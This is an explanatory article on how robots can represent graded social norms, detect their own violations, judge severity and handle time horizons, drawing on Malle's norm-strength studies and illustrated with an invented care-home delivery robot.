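# Graded Social Norms for Robots: Recognising a Violation and Adjusting Behaviour

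## What a social norm is and when a robot violates one

A social norm is an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, which enough members of a community follow and demand that others follow. Examples include queuing at a counter and lowering one's voice in a library. The psychologist Bertram Malle explained in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) that norms guide people's own conduct, make other people predictable and settle who does which job. Robots are now entering homes, workplaces and hospitals where such norms already apply, and they sometimes break them while doing exactly what their designers asked. To avoid repeating these violations, a robot needs a record of the norms, a way to notice that it has broken one, and a way to act differently afterwards. It also needs to judge how serious a violation is, because hardly anybody would treat failing to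 greet a colleague the same as passing on a patient's diagnosis.

### The working definition

The definition above follows *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019), which sets out what a machine would have to represent to follow human norms. The paper defines a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action A in a context C, provided that "a sufficient number of individuals in the community" follow the instruction and demand that the others follow it. "Action" here includes omissions and bringing about an outcome. The instruction need not be spoken aloud, since an earlier draft of the paper allows for instructions that people give to themselves.

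A norm's prevalence is the share of a community that follows it. Its strength is how firmly the community demands that people follow it, which in ordinary English ranges from "suggested" to "required". Prevalence and strength usually rise together, but Malle and colleagues point out that one can be high while the other is low. While a community is changing, its members may still demand something that fewer and fewer of them do. Nearly everyone may also follow a norm that nobody presses very hard, because following it benefits them. So a robot that only counted what people do would misjudge some norms. Suppose a third of a care home's night staff chat loudly at the nurses' station, but all of them would still object to noise on the ward. The norm of quiet still holds, and it is stronger than its prevalence would suggest.

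The definition doesn't specify how many people are "sufficient", so someone has to choose a threshold. In early research, Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in various everyday scenes, and reported prevalence rates from 94% for the most common norm down to 21% for the eighth. These figures seem to measure how many participants named each norm, not how many people obey it. Malle and colleagues would have the designer supply a starting estimate of prevalence, which the robot then updates by watching people and asking them. Malle wrote in Robohub that a robot should hold the norms of its own community, so a robot in elder care can learn how to behave in a senior home and have little idea how to act in a kindergarten. This doesn't fully settle whose norms the robot should follow within the home, since staff, residents and visitors may not demand the same things.

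The demand condition separates norms from preferences and collective habits. Many coffee drinkers add milk, but nobody insists that others do the same, so Malle and colleagues class the practice as a widespread preference. Getting in line to order the coffee is a norm because people expect it of one another. A norm is an instruction for a particular action in a particular context, while values such as fairness or dignity cover a much wider range of both. Respect for dignity may be why a care home keeps diagnoses confidential, but "respect dignity" does not specify what a robot should answer when a visitor asks what is wrong with the man in room 12.

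People often answer a violation with a sanction, meaning a response that expresses disapproval, from a frown to exclusion. Some theorists build sanctions into the definition of a norm. Malle and colleagues leave them out because a community might uphold a norm without ever having had to punish anyone. Under their definition, a robot can't treat silence as proof of good conduct. The visitor who learns a diagnosis from the robot may well thank it, even though the robot has violated a norm.

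A violation, then, is conduct that a norm in force in that context rules out, whether or not the robot intended it or anyone noticed. Avoiding a violation is not enough for compliance as Malle and colleagues define it. The agent must also know that the community follows and demands the norm, and try to follow it for that reason. A robot that stays silent all night because its loudspeaker failed at 21:00 has not violated a norm of quiet, but it has not complied with one in this sense either.

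### Three types of norm

Norms come in at least three types. A prescription is something one should do, a prohibition something one must not do, and a permission something one may do. Take an invented delivery robot in a care home, which holds five norms:

| Norm | Type | The home's word for it | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greet staff | Prescription | Suggested | The robot meets a member of staff |
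| Do not cut between two people talking | Prohibition | Objectionable | A conversation lies across the robot's path |
| Keep quiet at night | Prohibition (of noise) | Unacceptable | 22:00 to 06:00 |
| Bring medicine by the promised time | Prescription | Required | The robot has promised a time |
| Do not tell visitors a resident's diagnosis | Prohibition | Forbidden | The robot is dealing with a visitor |

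None of the five is a permission; an example would be that the robot may use the staff lift.

A norm's type determines its role in the robot's planning. In Malle and colleagues' scheme, prescriptions generate goals, with stronger prescriptions taking priority. Prohibitions stop the robot from pursuing a goal when doing so would involve a prohibited action or consequence, and permissions affirm goals the robot already has. The type also affects what a violation looks like, and permissions cannot be violated at all. The robot violates a prohibition by doing something that a sensor or bystander could detect. It can violate a prescription by doing nothing, so it would break the medicine norm if it stayed in its charging bay past the promised time.

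A norm must specify the context in which it applies. When Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions held in scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the answers applied to only one scene. In their account, context includes the place, the time, the kind of event, the people present and their roles, and the robot's own role. For example, a robot violates a norm if it tells a visitor a patient's diagnosis, but telling the nurse on duty may be part of its job.

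Malle and colleagues consider two ways of writing a norm. One is a conditional, C → 𝔻(A), meaning that if context C holds, action A has the status 𝔻 (prescribed, prohibited or permitted). The other is a relation, 𝔻(A, C), which ties the status to the action and the context together. They note that the conditional has unattractive properties for reasoning about duties. For example, standard logic counts an if-then statement as true whenever its "if" part is false, so the absurd rule "if it is night, the robot must shout" is true at noon. The relation avoids this because the absence of the context does not automatically make it true.

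### Violations and robot errors

A robot error is a failure to do the task as intended or expected. A robot can make an error without violating a norm, violate a norm without making an error, do both, or do neither.

The robot drops a towel in an empty laundry room and picks it up again. Dropping the towel is an error, but none of the five norms applies to it.

Designers have more trouble when a robot violates a norm even though every component works and the task succeeds. For example, a robot carrying medicine by the shortest route may arrive on time but drive between two residents who are talking. Or it may answer a visitor's question by giving out accurate information from a resident's record. Researchers have also produced such violations on purpose. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Scassellati) describes a game-playing robot that cheated, cursed or insulted people.

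The same event can also be both an error and a norm violation. If a navigation fault sends a robot to the wrong floor and the medicine arrives forty minutes later than promised, a technician would correctly describe this as a navigation error, and a nurse as a broken promise.

In the remaining case there is neither, though the robot's behaviour may still look odd. A robot that beeps loudly at 15:00, or tells the nurse a diagnosis, has done nothing wrong, so reporting a violation would be a false alarm. The opposite error is a miss, where the robot fails to recognise a real violation.

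Not all researchers on human–robot interaction divide things up this way, which affects how their numbers should be read. Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*, sorted the "error situations" in 201 videos from five experiments into social norm violations and technical failures. They define a violation as a departure from the expected script of an interaction, or the use of the wrong social signals, such as not looking at the person the robot is talking to. (A social signal is a verbal or nonverbal cue given during an interaction, deliberately or not.) They also borrow a distinction from the study of human error. In an execution failure, the robot attempts the right action but performs it incorrectly, for instance by losing its grip on an object. In a planning failure, it correctly performs the wrong action,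 for instance by asking for directions that somebody has already given. They observe that norm violations often arise from planning failures, while technical failures are usually execution failures. If that holds generally, a robot's ordinary fault log is a poor place to look for violations, because a slipping gripper can trigger a fault code but a needless question asked in a clear voice does not.

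*Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the broader concept of a social error, which is behaviour that departs from what a user expects and lowers the user's view of the robot's social competence. In one example, the user leaves the room and the robot announces that it will get on with the face recognition, then carries on as though someone were there. The paper sorts these errors into seven categories, of which social norms and routines are only one; others include emotion, engagement and the mechanics of conversation. Many of these errors would also count as violations under the definition of Malle and colleagues, since people demand, for example, that others not interrupt, but misreading a sad face is perhaps only a lack of skill.

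Annotations of 403 videos of conversations with Jibo, a tabletop robot, suggest that people can agree on when a robot has behaved badly. The annotators agreed on 91.3% of the segments that more than one of them had labelled (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.76). However, there were only three annotators, and they trained on the same guidelines and met to discuss the hard cases. Three people without that preparation would probably agree less.

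### How people read an expressive robot's mistakes

Whether bystanders take a robot's lapse for a malfunction or for bad manners may depend on how the robot moves. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) examined this with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot, in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, published in Science Robotics. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the procedure. Fifty healthy men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory with a Pepper that a human operator secretly controlled from a script. Half of them met an expressive version, which made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening. The others met a version that spoke the same lines but stayed motionless.

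Each man had two error-free interactions with the robot, Pepper, and then a third in which it made errors. Each interaction began with four minutes of small talk. The man then chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and the robot argued for one he had not chosen. After that he ranked five paintings, heard the robot's critique and could revise his ranking. In the third interaction, the robot made irrelevant remarks, defended its choices with bad logic, interrupted, and asked the man to repeat himself. A forehead sensor tracked activity in the front of the brain throughout. The researchers also measured the hormone oxytocin in saliva at three points, surveyed trust after each interaction, and counted from video how often the men changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion.

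Once the errors began, the robot's influence over decisions fell by more than half, and trust fell for both versions. With the expressive robot, but not the motionless one, brain activity rose in two regions and became more closely coordinated between them. The researchers associate one region with noticing broken expectations and the other with working out what another party intends. Oxytocin, popularly called the "love hormone", was associated with lower trust, most strongly during the expressive robot's errors. In their article for IMPO, *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, the researchers conclude that expressive cues shift how people perceive a mistake, from a technical malfunction to a social violation.

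That conclusion is an inference from brain activity, and a brain region can serve more than one purpose. The proposed chain from coordinated brain activity to oxytocin to lower trust to less influence comes from exploratory analyses. The errors also came last in the main procedure, so tiredness or boredom could explain part of the decline, although Topoglu and colleagues report "small, directionally consistent support" from checks that varied the order. All the participants were young men, and the study used only one robot design. The universities' accounts also do not quite match. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot, while Drexel University describes a sharp drop with both versions and reports that the difference was in whether lost trust carried over into behaviour. The finding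 that errors reduce trust in a robot, whether or not it is expressive, is better supported.

Both versions of Pepper also made the same mistakes, which the researchers had designed as breaches of cooperative norms. By the definition of a violation given above, the motionless robot therefore violated norms just as much as the expressive one. The researchers did not include a purely mechanical failure, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether nods and gestures would make a dropped tray count as an offence. For the care home, the experiment suggests that if the delivery robot is a plain box on wheels, people may put its interruptions down to a glitch, and their reactions will then be a poor guide to whether it broke a norm.

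### The steps in order

Because reactions can mislead, the home has to decide on its norms and grade them before the robot starts work. Each norm gets a strength and a time horizon, which is the period during which the norm applies and a violation can become apparent. The time horizon is a few seconds for a greeting and years for keeping a secret.

While working, the robot looks for violations by comparing its own conduct with the norms it already has, in a self-check, and by reading the social signals of the people around it. If something seems wrong, it has to identify which norm it broke. A nurse who frowns at 22:10 may object to the noise, or to the robot rolling through her conversation a moment earlier. The robot also has to judge the violation's severity, meaning how bad this particular breach was, given the norm's strength, the harm done, how long it lasted and whether it was deliberate.

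The robot can choose a fitting response only after that. It may have to stop what it is doing, and it may also have to make a repair, which means acting to undo the harm and restore the relationship. If it misses a greeting, it hardly needs to apologise, but if it discloses someone's diagnosis, it should tell a member of staff at once. The last step is to change its later behaviour. If its wheels squeaked outside the bedrooms tonight, it should take another corridor tomorrow night or ask someone to oil the wheels.

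## Grading norms from mild to serious

Scholars sorted norms into two classes long before anyone tried to measure their strength. The American sociologist William Graham Sumner separated folkways from mores, and the psychologist Elliot Turiel separated conventional rules from moral ones. Both distinctions can help a robot's designer, but a robot with only two classes could not rank two serious norms against each other.

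### Folkways, mores and moral rules

Sumner (1906), in *Folkways*, used "folkways" to mean the habits and customs that grow up as people in a group try to meet their needs. A folkway becomes one of the "mores" once people also believe that it serves the welfare of society. Sumner called folkways without that belief "usages", and they only spare people confusion. For example, people in some places show respect by covering the head and uncovering the feet, while people in others do the reverse, and either custom works if everyone knows which to expect.

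People now often use "folkways" for mild norms and "mores" for serious ones. Sumner, however, defined mores by the belief that they promote welfare, and he included even fashions and fads because people follow them in an attempt to live well. In the care home, greeting staff might be a usage. Night quiet, punctual medicine and confidentiality would all count as mores because they protect residents, so the robot still couldn't tell which of the three people demand most firmly.

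The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* reviews the experiments, begun in the 1970s, on which Turiel's distinction rests. An experimenter describes a child hitting another child, or wearing pyjamas to school, and asks whether it was wrong. The experimenter then asks whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it, or if it happened in another place or at another time. Turiel classes the judgement as moral if the participant answers yes to every question, and as conventional if the participant thinks the wrongness depends on the authority and the place. Most children gave different answers for the two kinds of case by their fourth birthday, and often earlier.

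Turiel's question about authority can help a home decide who may switch a norm off. Hardly anybody would blame the robot for obeying a manager who told it to stop greeting staff, but residents would still have a complaint if the manager told it to read out diagnoses in the lobby. A norm that a manager can switch off may still be a strong one while it is in force. Some norms are partly conventional and partly moral. The home could start its quiet hours at 21:30 instead of 22:00, but a robot that wakes a frail resident harms her under either schedule.

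Turiel's classes are also less clear-cut outside the childhood wrongs used in most of the early studies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) and later Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) asked about adult wrongs such as whipping, slavery and wife beating, and the answers departed sharply from the expected pattern, though other researchers dispute the methods. Shaun Nichols found that people judged a dinner guest who spat in his own water glass much as they judged a child who hit another, even if the host had allowed spitting. When Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated the experiment, 71% of participants thought the spitting had a bad effect on the other guests. A rule of etiquette can therefore seem moral to people who think breaking it harms someone.

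Malle, in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020), suggests that "moral" and "conventional" may be two typical cases on one continuum. Talking on the phone in a train breaks a weaker prohibition than pushing a passenger to the ground, but deontic logic, the formal logic of duties, has only one operator for everything prohibited and one for everything prescribed. People grade violations as more or less wrong, but these judgements also depend on the outcome and what the offender was thinking, so they are poor evidence about the norm itself. Malle therefore tested norms separately from judgements of violations, through the words people use for the norms.

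### Malle's four studies

He started from the way people teach norms. A local explaining customs to a visitor mentions an action and a context, and conveys how much the norm matters by choosing a word such as "recommended" or "mandatory". If strangers put such words in the same order, they probably share a graded idea of norm strength rather than treating the words as loose synonyms.

All four studies recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first study, each participant dragged 23 terms into order, either from very strongly prescribed to not prescribed or from very strongly prohibited to not prohibited. The instructions gave examples only for the extremes, such as killing someone out of hatred (very strongly prohibited) and sitting at the back of a cinema (not prohibited).

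Ranking forces people to separate words even if they see no difference between them, so participants in the second study rated the words from 1 to 10 instead. Malle also divided the words into two sets that shared a few words, to test whether a word's neighbours changed its apparent strength. The neighbours had little effect, as the shared words' ratings differed by an average of 0.09 points between the sets. The average ratings also had a correlation of 0.98 with the first study's average ranks, where 1 is a perfect match.

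"Barred" and "forbidden" overlapped slightly at the top of that scale, so the third study extended it to 11 points. Participants now imagined joining a new community and learning its norms. They also judged seven words for permission, not all of which were quite neutral. "Permitted" suggested slight encouragement, "tolerated" suggested slight discouragement, and "discretionary" suggested neither.

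In the fourth study, each participant first ranked and then rated eight terms. For example, participants rated how strongly a community tries to deter a behaviour when somebody says it is "barred", from 1 ("a little bit") to 11 ("extremely"). Malle kept the terms that stayed distinct in both tasks, meaning that the 95% confidence intervals (ranges of plausible values) for their averages did not overlap.

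| Study | People analysed | Task | Match between individual and group | Match between two individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | Rank 23 terms | 0.60 prescriptions, 0.76 prohibitions | 0.37, 0.59 |
| 2 | 393 | Rate 10 to 13 terms, 1–10 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.54, 0.60 |
| 3 | 196 | Rate 12 or 13 terms, 1–11 | 0.57, 0.68 | 0.35, 0.48 |
| 4 | 190 | Rank, then rate, 8 terms | 0.74 to 0.83 across tasks | 0.54 to 0.69 |

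The fourth column gives the average correlation between one person's answers and the group's. The last column gives the intraclass correlation, a much stricter measure of how well one randomly chosen person's answers stand in for another's. For comparison, Malle found values of 0.72 and 0.51, respectively, in data where people judged how bad various negative behaviours were. So people agree about the strength of these words roughly as well as they agree about how bad behaviours are.

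These figures include people whose answers ran opposite to the group's. Malle later removed them, which raised agreement. For prohibitions in the first study, it rose from 0.59 to 0.79 on the stricter measure. Some of these people may simply have ranked the list upside down. There were few of them in most of the studies, but in the third they were 15 of the 101 people who rated prescriptions.

The final scale has five words on each side:

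| Prescription | Mean | 95% interval | Prohibition | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested | 5.36 | 4.93–5.79 | Frowned upon | 4.25 | 3.94–5.08 |
| Encouraged | 6.31 | 5.88–6.74 | Objectionable | 5.89 | 5.48–6.30 |
| Called for | 7.31 | 6.89–7.73 | Unacceptable | 7.31 | 6.84–7.78 |
| Expected | 8.87 | 8.56–9.18 | Barred | 9.47 | 9.08–9.86 |
| Required | 10.30 | 10.09–10.51 | Forbidden | 10.58 | 10.40–10.76 |

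Unlike the other intervals, the one for "frowned upon" is not centred on its mean, so at least one of its three numbers is probably a misprint. The three are therefore unreliable for a designer's calculations.

Even "suggested" averaged 5.36, close to the middle of the scale, so a robot that treated every suggestion as optional would take the word more lightly than these participants did. The two halves of the table are hard to compare. "Called for" and "unacceptable" have the same mean, but one group rated how strongly a community wants something done, and a different group rated how strongly it tries to deter something. For the care home, "forbidden" scores slightly above "required", but their intervals overlap, so the scale gives no good reason to rank confidentiality above punctual medicine, or the reverse.

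Malle recruited English speakers online and did not test other languages. The participants rated the words without any particular action attached, and he leaves open whether an "unacceptable" harm is always worse than an "objectionable" one. The order of the words is much better supported than the distances between them. The steps from "suggested" to "encouraged" and from "encouraged" to "called for" are each about one point, but he does not know whether they are equal increases in strength.

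Another weakness is that he used the fourth study both to select the most distinct words and to calculate their means, which tends to make the words look more distinct than they would in a fresh sample. Most of them had already separated in the third study, though, so the order is unlikely to be due to chance. The intervals also describe averages, so an individual nurse may well think "objectionable" stronger than "unacceptable". A home that uses these words should therefore show its staff the whole list in order.

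### From words to numbers

A planning program usually needs numbers. In their 2019 paper on norm competence, Malle and colleagues proposed replacing the three categories of prescribed, permitted and prohibited with a value between 0 and 1. Zero means prohibited, 0.5 means permitted and 1 means prescribed. A norm becomes stronger as its value moves away from 0.5 in either direction. A robot should therefore rank norms by their distance from 0.5. If it handled the highest values first, it would put its strongest prohibition last.

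*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) uses a scale from −1 for the strongest prohibitions, through 0 for permissions, to +1 for the strongest prescriptions. The sign gives the type of norm and the size gives its strength.

Neither paper supplies a formula for turning the 11-point ratings into these values. One simple possibility is to treat a rating of 1 as neutral and a rating of 11 as the extreme. If m is a word's mean rating, the value on the 0-to-1 scale is then

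- for a prescription, 0.5 + (m − 1)/20
- for a prohibition, 0.5 − (m − 1)/20

For "suggested", this gives 0.5 + 4.36/20, or about 0.72. The table applies the same formula to the five care-home norms as an illustration, and nobody has measured these values in a care home.

| Norm | Word | Mean rating | 0-to-1 value | −1-to-+1 value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greet staff | Suggested | 5.36 | 0.72 | +0.44 |
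| Do not cut between two people talking | Objectionable | 5.89 | 0.26 | −0.49 |
| Keep quiet at night | Unacceptable | 7.31 | 0.18 | −0.63 |
| Bring medicine by the promised time | Required | 10.30 | 0.97 | +0.93 |
| Do not tell visitors a diagnosis | Forbidden | 10.58 | 0.02 | −0.96 |

The formula assumes that the steps are equal and that a rating of 1 means no demand, although participants saw it labelled "a little bit". Another designer could ignore the ratings and space the five words evenly, so that "suggested" becomes 0.6 and "forbidden" becomes 0. The confidentiality norm is about 2.2 times as far from neutral as the greeting norm when the ratings are used, but five times as far with even spacing. The three prohibitions keep their order under both methods, so a robot can safely use that order. If it adds up the penalties for several violations, however, the result may depend on which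 conversion its designer chose.

Malle and colleagues also describe a way to include prevalence by treating it as uncertainty around a norm's value, expressed as a confidence interval. Suppose everyone in the home greets staff, but a third of the night shift ignores the quiet hours. The robot might then store a value of 0.72 with a narrow interval for greeting, and 0.18 with a wide interval for night quiet.

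A single interval is compact, but it can hide why it is wide. Many people might break the norm, they might disagree about its strength, or the robot might have asked only four of them. Each cause needs a different remedy, and in the last case the remedy is to ask more people. *A General Methodology* avoids the problem by storing a norm as five separate items: the community, the context, the action, the type with its strength, and the prevalence. The robot can then attach one interval to the strength and another to the prevalence. For a home with only a few norms, the extra storage is negligible.

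### Getting grades for a real site

A published scale supplies the words for grading norms, but the people at the site must decide which word fits each norm. They first need to list the contexts the robot will work in. For a hospital robot, Malle, Rosen and colleagues would begin with about a dozen broad contexts, such as a hallway or a patient's room, and then split them where the norms differ. A patient's room with a visitor, for example, is a different context from one where the patient is alone.

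They also tested two ways of finding out which norms belong to a context. In the first, 80 people recruited online saw pictures of places such as a library, a beach or a restaurant. For each picture, one group had a minute to type whatever one is "supposed to do here", and the other group typed whatever one is "not allowed to do here". In the second, 100 people saw a picture and a series of actions. Some pressed a key to say whether each action was prescribed in that place, and others to say whether it was prohibited. Half the actions came from the first study's most common answers for that place, and half from its answers for other places.

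People agreed much more when recognising norms than when thinking of them. They also listed about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per place. If the home only asks an open question about what the robot should know, it will probably hear a lot about greeting people and delivering on time, and less about what the robot must never say. So after collecting free answers, it should show people a list of candidate prohibitions. Malle, Rosen and colleagues recommend taking further candidates from training materials, manuals and interviews with the people affected. This gives the robot a starting set of norms, which it and its users will later refine.

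Grading can be quick. Each person reads a norm with its context and picks one of the five words on the relevant side. The context has to be specific, because a cook thinking of lunch and a nurse thinking of 3 a.m. will answer "Is noise acceptable?" differently. The home should ask residents and visitors as well as staff, and note which group each answer came from.

The home can then measure agreement as Malle did, by correlating each person's grades with the group's. Its results are likely to be less precise than his, because about 95 people rated each side of his final scale. If 20 people in a home rated their norms on the same scale and differed as much as his participants did, the confidence intervals would be roughly twice as wide, and those for norms as close as "objectionable" and "unacceptable" would overlap. A small home may therefore do better with three distinguishable grades than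 with five.

Averages can also hide a disagreement. Suppose 11 members of staff call it "objectionable" for the robot to enter a bedroom without announcing itself, and 9 residents call it "forbidden". If the home numbers the five prohibitions from 1 to 5 and takes the mean, it gets 3.35. The nearest word is "unacceptable", which nobody chose. The home should record each group's answer, decide whose demand counts in a bedroom, and write down why. Residents have an obvious claim, since the bedrooms are theirs.

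Some norms shouldn't depend on a vote. Malle and colleagues recommend starting a robot with a set of legal, moral and social norms and letting it learn more afterwards. If the law protects medical records, telling visitors a diagnosis stays "forbidden" even if most visitors would rate it as less serious.

Observation can help the home check its grades. Malle and colleagues list three signs of a strong norm: people follow it consistently, they insist on it in forceful terms, and they react sharply when somebody breaks it. But when people obey a prohibition, there is usually nothing to see. A robot that watched nurses deliver medicine on time for a month would probably never notice them declining to discuss a diagnosis. People also rarely praise others for doing what a norm requires. Where nearly everyone behaves well, there is little disapproval to observe either, so seeing few of these signs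 is only weak evidence that a norm is mild.

As a last check before deployment, people can review the robot's plans. Malle, Rosen and colleagues propose a game in which the program suggests a series of actions and people from the community correct it. A nurse might say that it matters more for the robot to announce itself than to get through an open door quickly. This correction shows only which of two norms is stronger, but that is often enough, and people can probably compare two norms more reliably than they can choose a number for each. The method had not been fully tested when they published it.

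### Context and culture

Norms often fail to carry over between contexts, especially prescriptions. In the first of the two studies by Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 70 of the 80 most common prescriptions appeared in only one of the eight places, compared with 37 of 80 prohibitions. A designer who gives "be quiet" a single grade for the whole building will get it wrong somewhere. A robot in a patient's room should generally be quiet, but it should answer if the patient asks it something and announce itself when it brings medication. These are separate contexts, each with its own instruction and grade.

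Whole societies differ too. The psychologist Michele Gelfand calls a society tight if it has strong norms and tolerates little deviation, and loose if its norms are weaker and it tolerates more. The same greeting might be "suggested" in a care home in a loose society and "expected" in a tight one. But a national tendency is only a first guess at how strict any particular home is.

Studies that tested Turiel's classes abroad suggest that such differences can be large. Richard Shweder and colleagues interviewed orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar and Christians and Jews in Chicago. Both groups thought it wrong to kick a sleeping dog. The Indian participants also considered it quite a serious transgression for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, but the Americans saw nothing wrong with it.

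Turiel and his colleagues replied that the two groups held different beliefs about the consequences. The Indian participants believed that if the son ate chicken, his father's soul would not receive salvation. If that explains the disagreement, both groups condemn harm but disagree about which acts cause it. This gives anyone grading norms a reason to ask people why they chose a word. Staff may regard a food delivery to a grieving family as routine while the family believes it does harm, and no one could tell why from the grade alone.

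Wealth may influence how people grade a violation more than nationality does. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues asked people in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre and Recife, about taboo acts chosen to be harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. People in Recife were more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat the acts as moral wrongs, but the difference between richer and poorer people within each city was much larger than the difference between the cities. A manufacturer that ships one set of grades per country could therefore misjudge many of the people in a single building, where managers, cleaners and residents may come from very different backgrounds.

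Neither study measured norm strength with Malle's words. Haidt asked whether somebody should stop or punish the person and whether the custom would be wrong in another country. Turiel's colleagues reject the punishment question as a test of whether a judgement is moral. The studies support asking each community about its own norms, but they don't give designers numbers for adjusting a grade from one country to another. A home that works in Portuguese or Hindi would also have to find its own words, order them by strength, and check that local people agree on the order.

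### Strength and severity

A norm's strength stays the same from one violation to the next, while severity is specific to each violation. For example, the home grades the norm of quiet at night as "unacceptable" to break.

On Monday at 22:05, the robot's wheel squeaks for two seconds in an empty corridor, and nobody wakes. On Tuesday at 03:00, the robot plays its arrival chime outside a bedroom. A nurse tells it to stop, but it continues for ten minutes and wakes three residents, one of whom falls on the way to the door. The robot breaks the same norm on both nights, and the norm is equally strong each time. Tuesday's violation is far more severe because it does more harm, lasts longer and continues after a clear instruction to stop.

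A severe violation of a weaker norm can therefore be worse than a slight violation of a stronger one. Bringing medicine on time is "required", but few people would think a robot bringing a vitamin tablet a minute late was as bad as Tuesday's chime.

Malle expects his scale to strongly predict how wrong people judge a violation to be. That is plausible when everything else is equal, but he also notes that such judgements depend on the outcome and the offender's state of mind, and he did not ask anyone to judge a violation in his four studies. A robot that judges severity only from its table of grades would report Monday's squeak and Tuesday's chime as equally bad.

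The strength of a norm and the severity of a violation are easy to confuse because harm affects both. Malle and colleagues suggest that a norm's strength depends partly on how serious the consequences of breaking it are. The harm that noise usually does helps to explain why a home requires quiet at night, while the harm done on a particular night helps to determine how severe that violation was. If the home uses one number for both, a single bad night could move night-time noise up to "forbidden". The robot might then be slow to sound an alarm the next time it finds a resident on the floor at 3 a.m.

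## Time horizons and choosing between conflicting norms

A robot cannot infer how long a norm applies from how strong it is. Designers can easily confuse three durations: how long the norm binds, how soon anyone can establish a violation, and how long the consequences last. Suppose the care-home robot tells a visitor that a resident has dementia. The norm against disclosing the diagnosis had bound the robot since it first read the resident's record, and would have bound it for years more. The violation took three seconds, and anyone with access to the robot's speech log could establish it immediately. The resident may face gossip about her diagnosis for the rest of her life.

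If a robot promises at 14:00 to bring medicine by 15:00, the norm to deliver it binds for an hour. Nobody can establish a violation before 15:00, even if the robot hasn't left its charging bay. Lateness may have no consequences for a vitamin but serious ones for insulin. A norm's time horizon covers how long the norm binds and how long it takes to establish a violation, but not the consequences.

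### Four kinds of time horizon

Researchers who check whether businesses comply with laws and contracts have already drawn most of the distinctions a robot needs. In *Modeling Obligations with Event-Calculus*, Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn (2014) treat time as a sequence of separate instants and ask which obligations are in force at each one.

A punctual obligation is in force at a single instant, and failing to fulfil it then is a violation. A maintenance obligation is in force continuously from one instant to another, or indefinitely if it has no end point, and a single lapse violates it. An achievement obligation must be fulfilled at least once by the end of a period, so it is violated only if the whole period passes without that happening.

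| Norm | Kind | How long it binds | Earliest proof of a violation | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greet staff | Momentary | A few seconds | When the person has passed | A moment's coolness |
| Do not cut between two people talking | Maintained | While the conversation lies in the path | At once | Minutes of irritation |
| Keep quiet at night | Maintained | 22:00 to 06:00 | At the first noise | A lost night's sleep, or a fall |
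| Bring medicine by the promised time | Deadline | From the promise to the promised time | At the promised time | None to lasting harm |
| Do not tell visitors a diagnosis | Standing | Without end | At once | Years |

Some prohibitions apply only for a limited time. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) gives the example of a person who tests positive for Covid-19 and may not leave the house for the next 15 days. During an outbreak, a care home might similarly impose a two-week ban on its robot carrying trays between floors.

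The robot also has to distinguish a rule from the duties that rule creates. The home may keep the rule "greet staff" for years, but each meeting creates a new duty that lasts a few seconds. If the robot stored one time horizon for both, it might greet the first nurse of the day and then delete the rule.

### "Always" and "eventually"

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about a sequence of moments. Its "always" operator is written G or □, and its "eventually" operator F or ◊. If p is a statement, G p means that p is true now and at every later moment, while F p means that p is true now or at some later moment. With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", two of the care-home norms become:

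- G(night → ¬noise)
- G ¬(robot tells a visitor a diagnosis)

A single disclosure breaks the second norm. The robot can detect that violation as soon as it happens, but it can never determine that it has complied permanently, because it might still disclose something later.

"Eventually" works the other way round. A single delivery fulfils F(deliver) permanently, but no finite record can show a violation. If the robot has delivered nothing after n moments, however large n is, it could still deliver at moment n + 1, which would make the formula true of the whole sequence. So a robot that has carried the same tablets for months without delivering them would not yet have broken the norm.

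A deadline solves this. LTL has a further operator, "until": p U q means that q becomes true at some moment and that p is true at every moment before it. The medicine norm can then be written as

G(promise → (¬due U deliver))

Whenever the robot promises a delivery, it must deliver by the due time or it violates the norm. An assessor should search a robot's norms for any "eventually" without a deadline, because the robot can postpone such a duty indefinitely and its self-check will never report a violation. For example, a duty to tell a nurse about a spill needs a time limit as much as a duty to deliver medicine does.

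Temporal logic formulas describe what happens, whereas a norm requires something whether or not it happens. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argued that temporal logic might therefore be unsuitable for real-life norms, and constructed a paradox from obligations, permissions and the duties that arise when someone breaks an obligation. Alechina and Dastani (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that he had refuted only one translation, in which "obligatory" means "always true" and "permitted" means "eventually true". That translation is clearly poor, because a robot that may use the staff lift need never use it. A designer can avoid the problem by using the formula only to describe compliant conduct, and recording separately that the home requires this conduct and how strongly.

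### After a missed deadline

The medicine formula identifies a violation at 15:00 but doesn't specify what the robot should do afterwards. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) studies this problem with examples from commerce. A customer who misses the 30-day limit on an invoice still has to pay it. A baker who doesn't deliver a cake in time for a wedding no longer has to deliver it, since the guests have no use for it, but the couple may not have to pay.

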